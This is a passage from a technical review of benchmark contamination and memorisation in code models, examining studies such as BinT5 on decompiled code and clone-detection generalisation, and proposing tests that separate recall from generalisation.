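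*LessLeak-Bench* reports averages far below the 14% to 23% that Hernández López and colleagues found, but both sets of figures could be right. CodeTrans, Python-150 and TL-CodeSum, like CodeSearchNet, consist of code from public repositories. Many of the 83 benchmarks in *LessLeak-Bench* contain problems that people wrote for testing, and StarCoder's developers had removed some well-known benchmarks from its pretraining data.

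The overlap rate also depends on the pretraining data. BigCloneBench overlapped by less than 5% with CodeSearchNet, but more than half of its test fragments were in StarCoder's pretraining data.

Zhou and colleagues probably also missed some copies because StarCoder's pretraining samples are whole files, while many test samples are single functions. If a function with 80 distinct shingles occurs word for word in a file with 1,000, their Jaccard similarity is 80/1,000, or 0.08, far below the threshold of 0.7. Hernández López and colleagues avoided this problem because CodeSearchNet consists of functions.

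Containment is a better measure here. It divides the number of shared shingles by the total in the test sample, so the function in the example would score 80/80, or 1. Evaluators could also split the pretraining files into functions before searching. This might change the result for Defects4J, a set of Java bugs where Zhou and colleagues found only two leaked samples out of 483. Hernández López and colleagues cite a study that found a significant overlap between Defects4J and The Stack, the source of StarCoder's data.

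The rate also rises sharply if evaluators count code that performs the same task but looks different. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports that a search of data used to train Olmo 3, an open model, found semantic duplicates for all the test problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of those from Codeforces. Zhou and colleagues had found leaks for only 0.4% of MBPP in StarCoder's data. The two studies examined different models and used different detectors and definitions. The Olmo 3 search also counted training samples that posed a more general version of the test problem.

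Standard filters miss most such duplicates. Several published filters together removed only 0.6% of the duplicate pairs for MBPP and 10.9% of those for Codeforces.

Exact copies of test problems can raise a model's score mainly on those problems, while semantic duplicates can also raise it on others. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MBPP. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 63% on that half but only to 49% on the other. Semantic duplicates of the same problems raised accuracy to 55% on the first half and 54% on the second. They also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another set of Python problems, from 55% to 67%. The standard errors are three to four points, so the smaller gains are uncertain, but the semantic duplicates seem to have taught the model something it could use on other problems.

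### Fine-tuning data that the base model already knows

The base model may also have memorised the samples used for fine-tuning. *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this for two datasets that pair written requests with code. OriGen has about 222,000 samples in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and Evol-CodeAlpaca-V1 has about 111,000 in several programming languages.

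The researchers had no access to the pretraining data, so they inferred memorisation from a score called Min-K% Prob. For each sample, they averaged the negative log probabilities of the 20% of tokens that the model rated least likely. A low score means the model gave even those tokens fairly high probabilities. The base models' scores on the code overlapped substantially with those of the fine-tuned models. The base models' scores on TOFU, a set of profiles of invented authors, suggested much weaker memorisation.

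This is only indirect evidence that the fine-tuning samples were in the pretraining data. Code is often more predictable than prose about invented people, so a model could score lower on the code even if it had never trained on it. Newly written Verilog would be a fairer comparison for OriGen.

Zhou and colleagues used perplexity to look for leaked samples in a set where half were known to have leaked. Of the samples with the lowest perplexity, usually only 40% to 50% had leaked, no better than choosing at random. Min-K% Prob is a different measure, but it also depends on how predictable the text is, so this result is another reason for caution.

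When Wang and colleagues removed the most memorised 10% of OriGen before fine-tuning, the model solved substantially more test problems on the first attempt. They argue that heavily memorised samples keep a model from learning more general solutions. The removed samples may also have been too easy to be useful.

Neither explanation means that leaked answers inflated the test scores, because the experiment concerns training samples. Wang and colleagues argue that this kind of memorisation makes fine-tuned models worse on new problems. But if someone split OriGen into training and test sets, the base model might already have memorised some of the test answers, and removing duplicates between the two sets wouldn't fix that.

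### Checking undisclosed pretraining data

Many developers don't publish their pretraining data, so evaluators can't calculate the overlap. Zhou and colleagues suggest searching the largest open collection instead. The Stack has a lookup tool that checks whether it includes a given piece of code. A match means another developer could easily have collected the same code, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that a private collection doesn't include it.

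Evaluators can also look for direct signs of recall by giving the base model a test input before fine-tuning and checking whether its output includes details it couldn't have inferred. For `fix_level`, a comment about a battery or a status bar would be such a sign. Output without such details doesn't show that the sample was new. Hernández López and colleagues' leaky model was given a function that paints an arrow and described it as painting a button's background, even though the function was in its pretraining data.

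In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified and reported signs that current models had memorized some of its tasks. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had trained on, because they had information that the task descriptions left out.

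A Chinese version of the statement, OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), gives figures for another problem with the benchmark. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that remembers the original fix can pass such a test when a model with an equally good solution of its own fails.

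Zhou and colleagues found that 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified leaked into StarCoder's data, but that figure is not a valid correction for a newer model's score. OpenAI's evidence shows that leaks occurred but doesn't establish what share of the tasks each model trained on.

When the pretraining data are public, evaluators should report how much of the test set also appears there and give separate scores for test samples with and without a pretraining copy. They should also state the fine-tuning method and the number of samples and epochs. People who pretrain their own model can avoid the problem by deduplicating their collection and setting aside the fine-tuning and test data before pretraining. If a model's pretraining data are undisclosed, testing it on code written after its developers stopped collecting data is safer than searching for old copies, although new code can still contain copied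 functions.

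## When the score survives: summaries of decompiled code

VulRepair lost most of its score when evaluators removed the copies, but some other models keep most of theirs. *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries* reports such a result for BinT5 and concludes that the model can handle new code. BinT5 is a version of CodeT5 that Al-Kaswan, Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned in 2023 to summarise functions recovered from compiled programs. The paper gives enough detail to check whether the conclusion follows.

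### Decompiled, demi-stripped and stripped code

A compiler discards comments and most of the names that programmers choose. It usually leaves a symbol table, which lists the names and locations of functions. Suppose a C programmer writes this:

```c
int cap_level(int level) {
    return level > 100 ? 100 : level;
}
```

After compilation, a decompiler might recover this:

```c
int cap_level(int param_1) {
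    int local_c;
    if (param_1 < 101) { local_c = param_1; }
    else { local_c = 100; }
    return local_c;
}
```

The function keeps its name because the name is in the symbol table, but the decompiler had to invent `param_1` and `local_c`.

Companies often strip their programs, deleting the symbol table to save space and hinder analysis, and many malicious programs are stripped too. Without the symbol table, the decompiler has to work out where each function begins and ends, and often gets this wrong. As Won, Ma and colleagues explain in *REBENCH* (2026), code decompiled with its symbols contains more information than analysts normally have, so tests that use it are easier than the real job.

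Al-Kaswan and colleagues also made an intermediate version, which they call demi-stripped. They decompiled the program with its symbol table and then replaced every name with a placeholder. The structure is still as good as in ordinary decompiled code.

### Scores with and without copies

The dataset, CAPYBARA, comes from C projects on GitHub. Al-Kaswan and colleagues began with 2.1 million functions and their decompiled versions. They took each summary from the comment directly above the source function, usually a single sentence. Most functions had no comment, and 214,587 samples remained after filtering. Only 14,245 samples from stripped programs remained, largely because the decompiler recovered far fewer functions from those programs.

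Each project went entirely into the training, validation or test set, in a ratio of about 80:10:10. Allamanis's detector still found many duplicates, and keeping one function from each group of duplicates cut the 214,587 samples by 63%, to 79,673. The stripped samples fell by 45%, to 7,826. Many of the copies came from bundled libraries such as SQLite, which can end up in both the training and test sets even when projects are kept whole.

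The researchers' main score includes copies, but they also retrained BinT5 on the deduplicated data.

| Code | BLEU-4 with copies | BLEU-4 without | Fall | Exact match with copies | Exact match without | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source C | 60.83 | 45.86 | 25% | 52.19% | 32.87% | 37% |
| Decompiled | 58.82 | 42.48 | 28% | 48.92% | 28.08% | 43% |
| Demi-stripped | 44.21 | 25.38 | 43% | 35.10% | 14.51% | 59% |
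| Stripped | 11.26 | 7.19 | 36% | 1.85% | 0.00% | 100% |

The stripped results come from a small test set, probably about 800 functions after deduplication.

The paper doesn't report how many test functions had a copy in training, but the scores suggest a minimum. If recalled copies explain the whole fall in exact match for decompiled code, at least (48.92 − 28.08)/(100 − 28.08), or 29%, of the test functions had a copy in training. This minimum assumes BinT5 got all of those functions right. It is only a rough estimate, because repeated functions within the test set could account for some of the fall.

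### The argument for generalisation

After retraining on data with no detected copies of the test functions, BinT5 still kept 72% of its BLEU score on decompiled code and reproduced 28% of the developers' summaries word for word. Its score should have collapsed if it had only been recalling copied functions. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that the model still writes many high-quality summaries, seems to have a deeper understanding of the data and is not just reproducing samples it has seen.

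They also tested whether having less training data could explain the fall. BinT5 did nearly as well when they trained it on half or a quarter of the samples, both with and without duplicates. Deduplication left 37% of the data, between those two fractions, so the smaller dataset probably explains little of the fall.

This result is weaker evidence of understanding. If a function occurs four times in the training set, a random half of the data has a 94% chance of including at least one copy, and a random quarter has a 68% chance. A model that only memorised would therefore lose less of its score than the cut in data suggests. The researchers give the high duplication factor and CodeT5's pretraining as possible reasons for the result. The deduplicated data avoid this problem, but a model may still need few samples if the same summaries recur often.

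### Repeated answers

Deduplicating code doesn't remove target duplicates, which are test samples whose expected answer also appears in training even though their code does not. Suppose a training function sorts a list by swapping neighbouring items, a test function sorts one by merging sorted halves, and both have the comment "Sort the list in ascending order". A detector that compares code would correctly treat the functions as different. But if a model has learned the comment from the training function, the word `sort` in the test function's name may be enough for it to repeat the comment.

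Al-Kaswan and colleagues found strong signs of this when they read 25 samples from the deduplicated test set with BLEU scores above 75. All 25 had a counterpart in the training set with a similar summary. The counterparts tended to have similar function names, but their decompiled bodies were significantly different. In one high-scoring sample, BinT5's summary differed from the reference only in starting a sentence about describing a datatype in XML with "Print" instead of "Dump".

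If the 25 were chosen at random, the share of high-scoring samples with such a counterpart is probably above 89%. These samples are the best evidence for the claim that BinT5 writes high-quality summaries of new code, so the finding weakens that claim considerably. However, the paper doesn't report how many low-scoring samples had a similar summary in training. If nearly all of them did, the presence of a similar summary wouldn't explain why some samples scored so much higher.

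Repeated answers are common in this kind of data. Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues (2020), in *Code to Comment "Translation"*, found that code comments repeat three-word phrases far more often than the English in a collection of translated news. They also compared input similarity with output similarity for 10,000 random pairs of samples from each dataset. Among pairs with some similarity in both, the correlation was 0.70 for German-to-English translation but below 0.15 for every code dataset. Removing similar code therefore does not reliably remove similar comments.

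The problem also exists outside code. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) reports that 60% of test answers also appeared in the training data, but only 30% of test questions had a duplicate there.

When BinT5 correctly reuses a description from its training data for a function with a different body, it is generalising to new code, though not to new descriptions. To choose the right description, it has to recognise something the new function has in common with the one in the training data. A reused description is just as useful as an original one to an analyst who needs to know that a function sorts a list.

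But a simple lookup can sometimes do almost as well as a neural model. Gros and colleagues used a standard search engine to find the training function most similar to each test function, then copied its comment. On a version of Funcom that its makers had split by project, this scored 18.2 BLEU, against 19.9 for the best neural model in the comparison. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* describes Funcom as already deduplicated, so this can happen even when the test set has no exact copies of training examples. Without a similar baseline for CAPYBARA, it is hard to tell how much BinT5 improves on lookup.

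### How much depends on names

BinT5 might need little more than a function's name to look up its summary. With duplicates in the data, removing only that name lowered BLEU on decompiled code from 58.82 to 46.99. Replacing all the other names as well, which produces demi-stripped code, lowered it slightly further, to 44.21. On deduplicated data, the gap in BLEU between decompiled and demi-stripped code was 17 points.

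Much of the score that remains after deduplication may therefore come from expanding a descriptive name into a sentence. This skill can work on functions unlike any in training, but it is of little use on stripped programs, where the names are missing. BinT5's deduplicated BLEU score on stripped programs was 7.19.

The demi-stripped results are also suspicious because BinT5 reproduced the developer's exact summary for 14.5% of functions, with no names to work from and no detected copies in training. People rarely choose the same words independently. Won and colleagues cite a study in which two developers had only a 6.9% chance of giving an identical function the same name, and a whole sentence leaves more room for variation. Some of BinT5's exact matches may be short, predictable comments, but at this rate, repeated summaries or undetected copies probably contributed too.

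Scores on other data suggest the same thing. *CodeT5* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports an average BLEU of about 20 for summaries of original source code in CodeSearchNet's six languages. BinT5 scored more than twice as much on deduplicated decompiled code, even though decompiled code is harder to read. CodeSearchNet is also deduplicated and split by project, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues used the same form of BLEU for BinT5.

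C is not one of the six languages, so the comparison is rough. The score also depends heavily on which comments are used. When the researchers skipped their filtering rules and always took the first sentence of the documentation, they had more than twice as many samples, but BLEU on source C fell from 60.83 to 36.97, a larger drop than deduplication caused. CAPYBARA's higher score may therefore reflect easier or more repetitive summaries rather than a better model.

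Some later datasets use different targets. *C-ing Clearly* (2025) describes a move towards longer summaries written by language models, because source comments can be terse and too specific to the implementation. The change should reduce the number of identical answers, although two copies of a function would probably still get very similar summaries.

### Copies the search could have missed

Some of the 25 counterparts may have been copies after all. Depending on the optimisation level, a compiler can substantially rearrange a function to make it faster or smaller. If two projects compile the same library at different levels, the same source function can produce two quite different decompiled bodies. The name and comment stay the same, which is the pattern Al-Kaswan and colleagues found in their high-scoring samples. CAPYBARA includes the source code, so comparing the original functions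 would show how often this happened.

Whether the search missed such pairs depends on which version of the code the researchers compared. All three large versions of CAPYBARA shrank to exactly 79,673 functions, which suggests that they used one list of duplicates for all three. If so, the demi-stripped data could also contain identical functions, because two functions that differed only in their names would pass as distinct and then become identical once placeholders replaced the names.

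Copies of short functions like `cap_level` could also have stayed in both the training and test sets, because these functions are well below the default minimum size in Allamanis's detector.

The study's search for duplicates did remove well over half the dataset, and it was not limited to exact copies. The researchers also read the high-scoring functions and judged their bodies significantly different. Undetected copies could plausibly explain part of the score, but nobody has shown that they explain most of it.

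### Possible leaks from pretraining

CodeT5's pretraining data included one million commented C functions from GitHub. CAPYBARA also consists of commented C functions from GitHub, so some overlap is likely. Al-Kaswan and colleagues couldn't measure it because they were unable to reach CodeT5's developers, who had not published the C data.

The researchers tested for leakage indirectly by fine-tuning GraphCodeBERT and a multilingual relative of it on CAPYBARA. Neither model had the extra C pretraining, yet they scored only about 5 and 3 BLEU points below BinT5. CodeT5 is also larger and has a pretrained decoder, which could explain some or all of that difference. They concluded that significant leakage was improbable.

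This is reasonable evidence that pretraining overlap accounts for only a small part of the score. The test would be stronger on deduplicated data, because copies within CAPYBARA could have given all three models many of the same answers during fine-tuning.

### A different test set

Deduplication changed the test set as well as the training set. The projects in the test set stayed the same, but the researchers kept only one function, chosen at random, from each group of duplicates. If a group had copies in both sets, the one they kept was more likely to be in the training set because that set was larger. The new test set therefore had a smaller share of widely copied library code and a larger share of code specific to one project.

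Such a change can matter a lot. When Gros and colleagues applied their lookup method to ten test sets from one dataset, each with different projects, the method's BLEU score ranged from 20.6 to 48.4. BinT5's 16-point drop on decompiled code is smaller than that range. The drop overstates or understates the effect of recall depending on whether library functions are easier or harder to summarise.

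However, the claim that BinT5 generalises rests on its deduplicated score, which is a valid measurement on the functions that remain, and not on the size of the fall. A changed test set is a more serious problem when estimating how many points the copies added. Lacomis and colleagues avoided this problem with DIRE by scoring one trained model separately on functions that were and weren't in its training data.

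### Good summaries with low scores

BLEU may also understate what BinT5 can do. Al-Kaswan and colleagues read 25 deduplicated samples that scored below 25 and judged about 11 of the summaries close in meaning to the reference and likely very useful. For the reference "Toggle usage of SIMD instructions" (instructions that process several values at once), BinT5 wrote "Enable or Disable the Simd Channel", which scored zero although it conveys most of the right idea.

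Later evidence supports their doubts about the metric. In *Beyond Text Matching*, Shang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had three reverse-engineering experts rate 411 summaries of stripped functions by eight models, including BinT5. BLEU scores agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings: Kendall's τ was 0.27 and the Spearman correlation was 0.35 (both would be 1 if the rankings matched perfectly). A BLEU score, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence of how useful a summary is.

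Eleven out of 25 is a small count, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 65%. The summaries were also judged only on usefulness, so BinT5 could have taken a low-scoring but useful sentence from the comment on another function. The name of the SIMD function, `vl_set_simd_enabled`, also contains most of the information its summary needed.

With the detected copies removed, BinT5 still matched 28% of the references for decompiled code, so recalling those copies is not the whole explanation for its score. It is unclear how much of that 28% required understanding the function's code, because repeated summaries, descriptive names and undetected copies could each have produced the same matches. Scoring the test functions separately by whether a similar summary occurs in the training data would be a good first step towards finding out.

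## Testing whether the remaining score is generalisation

A model that keeps a good score after deduplication may still be reusing training answers in ways that a search for similar code can't detect, as BinT5 may have done. The six kinds of test below, listed roughly in order of the effort they require, each rule out a different explanation for the score.

### Copying the nearest answer

The cheapest test replaces the model with a lookup. For each test sample, a nearest-neighbour baseline finds the most similar training sample and copies its target. Suppose the training set contains this function, with the summary "Add up the numbers in a list":

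```python
def add_up(items):
    total = 0
    for x in items:
        total += x
    return total
```

A test function called `multiply_all` is the same except that `total` starts at 1 and the loop uses `*=`. The two functions share three of their seven distinct identifiers and literals, a Jaccard similarity of 0.43, so most searches for near-duplicates would not flag them. If no training function is more similar, the baseline outputs "Add up the numbers in a list".

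The reference for one sample is "Multiply the numbers in a list". A wrong seven-word answer that shares five consecutive words with it gets a BLEU-4 score of 61, because the four fractions are 5/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4. The correct answer "Return the product of all values" would score zero without smoothing. A BLEU score of 61 on a test full of such samples would therefore be no evidence that a model can do more than look up answers.

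*Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2018) compared an earlier neural model with a baseline that copies commit messages, the short notes in which developers describe a change, from the training data. The neural model had scored 31.92 BLEU on 3,000 test changes. The baseline, NNGen, finds the five training changes whose word counts are most similar to those of the test change, picks the closest of the five by BLEU, and copies its message. NNGen scored 38.55. It took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the neural model had taken 38 hours to train on a graphics card.

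About 16% of the messages were automatic or trivial, such as "update changelog". When Liu and colleagues removed these and retrained the neural model, its score fell to 14.19, still behind NNGen's 16.42. In one of the remaining test changes, a developer had restricted a bug-finding tool to the project's main code. NNGen found a training change with the same added line and copied its message, "Only run findbugs for main", which was correct. The neural model generated a message about adding an unrelated project.

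Liu and colleagues also read 200 of the neural model's original messages and judged 71 of them good. For 70 of these, they found a nearly identical training message attached to a similar change. Human ratings of the two systems on the cleaned data were closer than their BLEU scores, averaging 1.46 out of 4 for NNGen and 1.34 for the neural model.

Lookup can also do well on deduplicated data. On Funcom, the lookup method that Gros and colleagues used came within two BLEU points of the best neural model, and *Yet Another Combination of IR- and Neural-based Comment Generation* (2021) also reports similar performance for the two approaches. *Retrieve and Refine* (2020) combines them by giving a neural network both the function and the summary of the most similar training function. This network scored 24.42 on Funcom, compared with 19.67 for the best network without retrieval. It scored only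 14.61 when given random summaries, so it relied heavily on the retrieved ones. But with retrieved summaries it also did better than copying alone, which scored about 18 in Gros and colleagues' test.

If a model only ties with the lookup baseline, that doesn't prove it works by lookup, because the two may succeed on different samples. Evaluators should compare their results sample by sample. If the model clearly beats the baseline, that rules out only the kind of lookup the baseline uses. The model may still match samples by features the baseline ignores, or combine several training answers. It is worth trying one baseline that compares tokens and another that compares embeddings.

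All the neural models in these comparisons are small and old. Current models may have a much larger lead over the baseline, but the baseline is so easy to run that there is no good reason to assume this without measuring it.

### Plotting the score against similarity

An average score can hide a large difference between test samples that resemble the training data and those that don't. To find it, evaluators measure how similar each test sample's code is to the closest training code, and how similar its target is to the closest training target. They then group the samples by similarity and score each group.

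Code similarity and target similarity both matter, because two examples can be alike in one and different in the other. Gros and colleagues point out that changing a `+` to a `*` and a 0 to a 1 can turn a sum into a factorial, which should have a completely different comment.

| Nearest training code | Nearest training target | What success on these samples suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | Little, because copying would also work |
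| Similar | Different | The model responds to small differences that matter |
| Different | Similar | The model can apply a known answer to new code |
| Different | Different | The model can produce a new answer for new code |

The second row is especially useful because copying the nearest answer would be wrong. Vulnerable functions paired with their patches are samples of this kind. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that look up information about known vulnerabilities before judging a function. Even when given the right information directly, the detectors judged only 51% of pairs correctly.

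Etemadi and Monperrus (2020), in *On the Relevance of Cross-project Learning with Nearest Neighbours*, show how uneven the results of pure copying can be. They divided NNGen's messages by where the nearest change came from. In 60% of cases it came from the same project as the test change, and the copied messages had an average BLEU of 13.13. In 38% it came from another project, and the average was 3.29. (They couldn't identify the project for the rest.)

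Evaluators should plot the copying baseline's scores next to the model's. Suppose a model scores 70% on the samples closest to the training data, 40% on the middle group and 10% on the most distant group, while the baseline scores 65%, 15% and 8%. The model's lead over the baseline is largest in the middle group, at 25 points, and is only 2 points on the most distant samples. An average over all the samples would not show this difference.

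A score that falls with distance from the training data doesn't prove memorisation, because the closer samples may be easier. Short functions tend to resemble one another, and a common target is easier to guess. Comparing samples of similar length removes part of this problem. There may also be too few distant samples to draw a conclusion. In Liu and colleagues' data, most test changes had a cosine similarity above 0.7 to their nearest training change. If a group has 50 samples and the model gets 30% of them right, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

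The plot also depends on what the similarity measure can detect. If the measure compares tokens, two functions that do the same job with different code will look unrelated, so a model could do well on "distant" samples because it trained on many versions of the same task.

### New projects and later dates

Changing the split between training and test data tests a more specific claim, for example that a model works on projects absent from its training data. This usually requires fine-tuning the model again.

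Splitting by project removes much of the overlap between training and test data and keeps the model from benefiting from a project's own names and conventions. Etemadi and Monperrus measured how much both matter for lookup, using 1,665 test changes from projects with more than 50 training changes. NNGen scored 17.06 BLEU when it searched every project and 2.68 when it searched every project except the test change's own. Searching only that project scored slightly higher than searching all of them, at 17.64.

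Their conclusion that no existing technique learned much across projects goes too far. They based it on the neural models doing worse than NNGen, but those models had also trained on changes from the same projects, and this experiment didn't test them without those changes. The result may not apply to other tasks either. Lookup nearly matched the neural models on Funcom even though that dataset is split by project, probably because developers in different projects write similar comments for similar functions.

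A project split is the right test for a tool that people will use on unfamiliar codebases. If a tool will only work on one company's code, it should learn that company's conventions, so training on the company's older code and testing on its newer code would be more realistic.

Splitting by date prevents a model from training on a later version of the test code. But the date on a file usually records when it entered a project, not when somebody wrote the code. If a developer pastes a ten-year-old copy of `fix_level` into a new app, the file looks new. Evaluators still have to search for copies after a date split, and it is safest to date each group of duplicates by its oldest known copy. The test code should also be newer than the base model's pretraining data.

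A lower score on newer code can have causes other than leakage, such as new libraries or changes in style. Plotting the score by month helps separate these causes. A sudden fall just after the end of the training data would point to leakage, while a slow decline would fit gradual changes in code. The low scores on PrimeVul, discussed earlier, don't show the effect of its date split alone.

### New functionalities

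Test code from a new project and a later year can still perform a task that appears many times in the training data. The strictest split therefore keeps all examples of certain tasks, such as sorting an array or copying a file, out of the training set.

Deduplication can't establish that the remaining score is generalisation. In clone detection, for example, a model must decide whether two pieces of code have the same functionality. A recursive Fibonacci function and one that uses a loop have little text in common, so a duplicate detector would correctly leave both in the dataset. If a random split puts some Fibonacci pairs in the training set and others in the test set, a model can do well by learning to recognise Fibonacci code, without learning how to compare two pieces of code in general. Allamanis left such functional clones out of his search for duplicates and expected the harm from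 duplication to look worse if evaluators counted them.

#### The CodeBERT study of 2022

Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT*, tested this on BigCloneBench. About 98% of its clone pairs are in the category with the least similar text. They fine-tuned CodeBERT on the version in CodeXGLUE, then drew two further test sets from the full dataset:

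| Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CodeXGLUE test set | 93.0% | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| Pairs of new code fragments | 98.2% | 52.4% | 68.3% |
| Pairs with new functionalities | 97.8% | 32.7% | 49.0% |

CodeBERT found almost all the clones in the original test but only a third of those with new functionalities. Recall is the best figure to compare because it doesn't depend on class balance. The high precision means little, since 97% of pairs in the full dataset are clones and almost any set of pairs labelled as clones would be mostly correct.

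The third test may have been too easy. CodeXGLUE doesn't record functionalities, and Sonnekalb and colleagues could recover them for only about 60% of the pairs. Some of the functionalities they treated as new may therefore have been in the training set.

#### Six models on unseen functionalities

In *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*, Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025) extended the test to six models. They found that the makers of nine leading clone detectors had all used random splits, although people often need to find clones of code that no training set covers. Microsoft, for example, has searched its software for copies of newly discovered vulnerable code.

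One functionality, copying a file, made up 60% of a widely used BigCloneBench subset. Kitsios and colleagues built a more even version with 23 functionalities, each with 100 clone pairs and 100 non-clone pairs. They trained three detectors: CodeBERT, ASTNN (which uses syntax trees) and CodeGrid (which uses the layout of code on the page). There were three tests:

- **One held out:** train on 22 functionalities and test on the remaining one, repeated for all 23.
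- **To Stack Overflow:** train on BigCloneBench and test on SemanticCloneBench, whose clones are correct answers to the same question on Stack Overflow.
- **From Stack Overflow:** train on SemanticCloneBench and test on BigCloneBench.

The table gives F1 with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Published F1, random split | One held out | To Stack Overflow | From Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
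| CodeBERT | 95.0 | 85.5 (82.3) | 65.7 (49.8) | 63.2 (50.9) |
| ASTNN | 93.8 | 77.3 (70.8) | 65.2 (48.7) | 42.7 (51.0) |
| CodeGrid | 97.8 | 66.7 (56.0) | 63.8 (51.0) | 49.8 (52.1) |

According to the paper's abstract, F1 fell by up to 48%, and by 31% on average. These figures are percentage points, and the largest fall in the table is 51 points, for ASTNN, rather than 48.

Judging by their accuracy, the models did even worse than those figures suggest. All these test sets are half clones and half non-clones, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In both tests involving Stack Overflow, all three models were within about two points of that. A detector that always answers "yes" on such a set has an F1 of 66.7, so a model can get a respectable-looking F1 of 65 without being able to tell clones from non-clones. ASTNN's F1 was 65.2 in one direction and only 42.7 in the other, mainly because it answered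 "yes" less often.

The tests with one functionality held out give the clearest evidence, because the source of the code stays the same. In these tests, F1 fell by 10 to 31 points, with an average of 19. When Kitsios and colleagues split the same balanced data at random, all three models scored above 92, so rebalancing the dataset didn't cause the fall.

A network can contain useful information even when it performs poorly on new functionalities. The researchers replaced each model's final classifier with one trained by contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of clones together and pushes those of non-clones apart. With the same training data, CodeBERT's accuracy in the Stack Overflow test rose from 49.8% to 84.8%. Across all nine results, F1 rose by about 9 points on average.

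#### Whether pretraining explains the language models' small loss

Kitsios and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, all well behind current models, without fine-tuning them. Each prompt contained one example of a clone pair and one of a non-clone pair, taken either from the functionality being tested or from another one. When the examples came from another functionality, F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.61 for Llama, from 0.64 to 0.59 for GPT-4o and from 0.70 to 0.68 for DeepSeek, an average drop of 0.03. The researchers conclude that language models generalise better to unseen functionalities.

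Exposure in pretraining could explain much of this. Under the paper's definition, a functionality is unseen if the model hasn't explicitly learned to classify its clones, even if pretraining included code for it. These models had almost certainly trained on many functions that copy files or compute Fibonacci numbers. More than half of BigCloneBench's test fragments were in the pretraining data for StarCoder, an older model. If a model has already learned a task well, one more example in the prompt will make little difference.

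Kitsios and colleagues reply that the language models scored slightly lower than the fine-tuned ones on BigCloneBench, which makes memorisation less likely. This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised the labels, but they could still have been familiar with the code. Their lower scores may come from BigCloneBench's loose definition of a clone, under which any two pieces of code that copy a file are clones, whatever else they do. On OJ, a collection of student programs with a stricter definition, the same models had an F1 of 95% to 99%, and Kitsios and colleagues accept that memorisation is possible there.

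The tests also removed every training pair for a functionality from the fine-tuned models' data, but only one example from the language models' prompts, so we would expect the language models' accuracy to fall less. Their accuracy was also lower to begin with, which left less room for a fall, and with only 404 test pairs, a fall of two points could easily be chance. On unseen functionalities, they scored 63% to 68%, well above guessing but below the 82% that CodeBERT reached with one functionality held out.

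The 3-point fall shows that these models don't depend much on a matching example in the prompt, but not how they would do on a functionality that is new to them. A better test, which no one has run yet, would use an open model with published pretraining data and choose functionalities that rarely or never occur in that data.

### Altering the input

Perturbation tests change an input slightly, without changing the right answer, and measure how far the score falls. A memorised answer depends on the exact input, so the score should fall suddenly if the model has memorised answers and gradually if it has learned a general skill.

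*Learned or Memorized?* applies this to eight open models and 19 benchmarks. If the input is code, the software renames variables to random strings, changing more of them at each of five levels. If it is a written request, another model paraphrases it more and more freely. The model under test answers three times at each level, and its sensitivity is the largest fall in average score from one level to the next:

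sensitivity = max over *k* of (score at level *k* − score at level *k* + 1)

Suppose a model scores 0.9 on the original input and 0.85, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.15 on the altered versions. Its sensitivity is 0.6, the largest drop between consecutive scores (from 0.8 to 0.2). Another model that falls from 0.9 to 0.15 in five equal steps loses just as much in total, but its sensitivity is only 0.15 because its score drops gradually.

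| Task | Typical sensitivity | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Below 0.4 | StarCoder on APPS, about 0.8 |
| Writing tests | 0.4–0.7 | None |
| Repair | 0.5–0.8 | Defects4J, 0.2–0.4 |
| Vulnerability detection | 0.4–0.8 | CVEFixes, below 0.1 |
| Summarisation | Below 0.3 | None |

QwenCoder and CodeLlama were the least sensitive when writing code. StarCoder was among the most sensitive when writing tests as well, and was especially sensitive on ConDefects, a repair benchmark.

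High sensitivity can have causes other than memorisation. The paper suggests that a model may lack the knowledge to handle the altered version. Renaming also makes code harder to understand. Chance can also raise the measure. If an answer either passes or fails, one different result out of three moves the average by a third, and taking the largest of several such changes pushes the measure up. The researchers repeated the procedure three times and averaged the results, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

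Low sensitivity doesn't prove generalisation. The paper treats the results for CVEFixes and Defects4J as a challenge to the common suspicion that models have memorised these datasets. But it also suggests that a model trained on a heavily duplicated sample may learn to tolerate small changes to it without being able to handle larger ones. A simpler possibility in vulnerability detection is that the detector gives nearly every function the same answer, which would keep its sensitivity close to zero however poor it is.

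People who fine-tune a model can check which test samples have a copy in the training set, unlike the researchers here, who didn't know what was in most of the pretraining data. They can then make the same changes to samples with and without a copy and compare how much the score falls. If it falls equally on both, the model is probably just brittle. A much larger fall on the copied samples would be good evidence of memorisation, if the two groups are about equally difficult.

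### Comparing with a model trained without the sample

The most direct test compares two models that differ only in whether they trained on a given sample. If both answer it correctly, the answer didn't depend on training on that sample. Hernández López and colleagues used this design for pretraining with their leaky and non-leaky models. It usually takes less compute for fine-tuning, because evaluators can start from the same base model and leave out a different part of the dataset each time.

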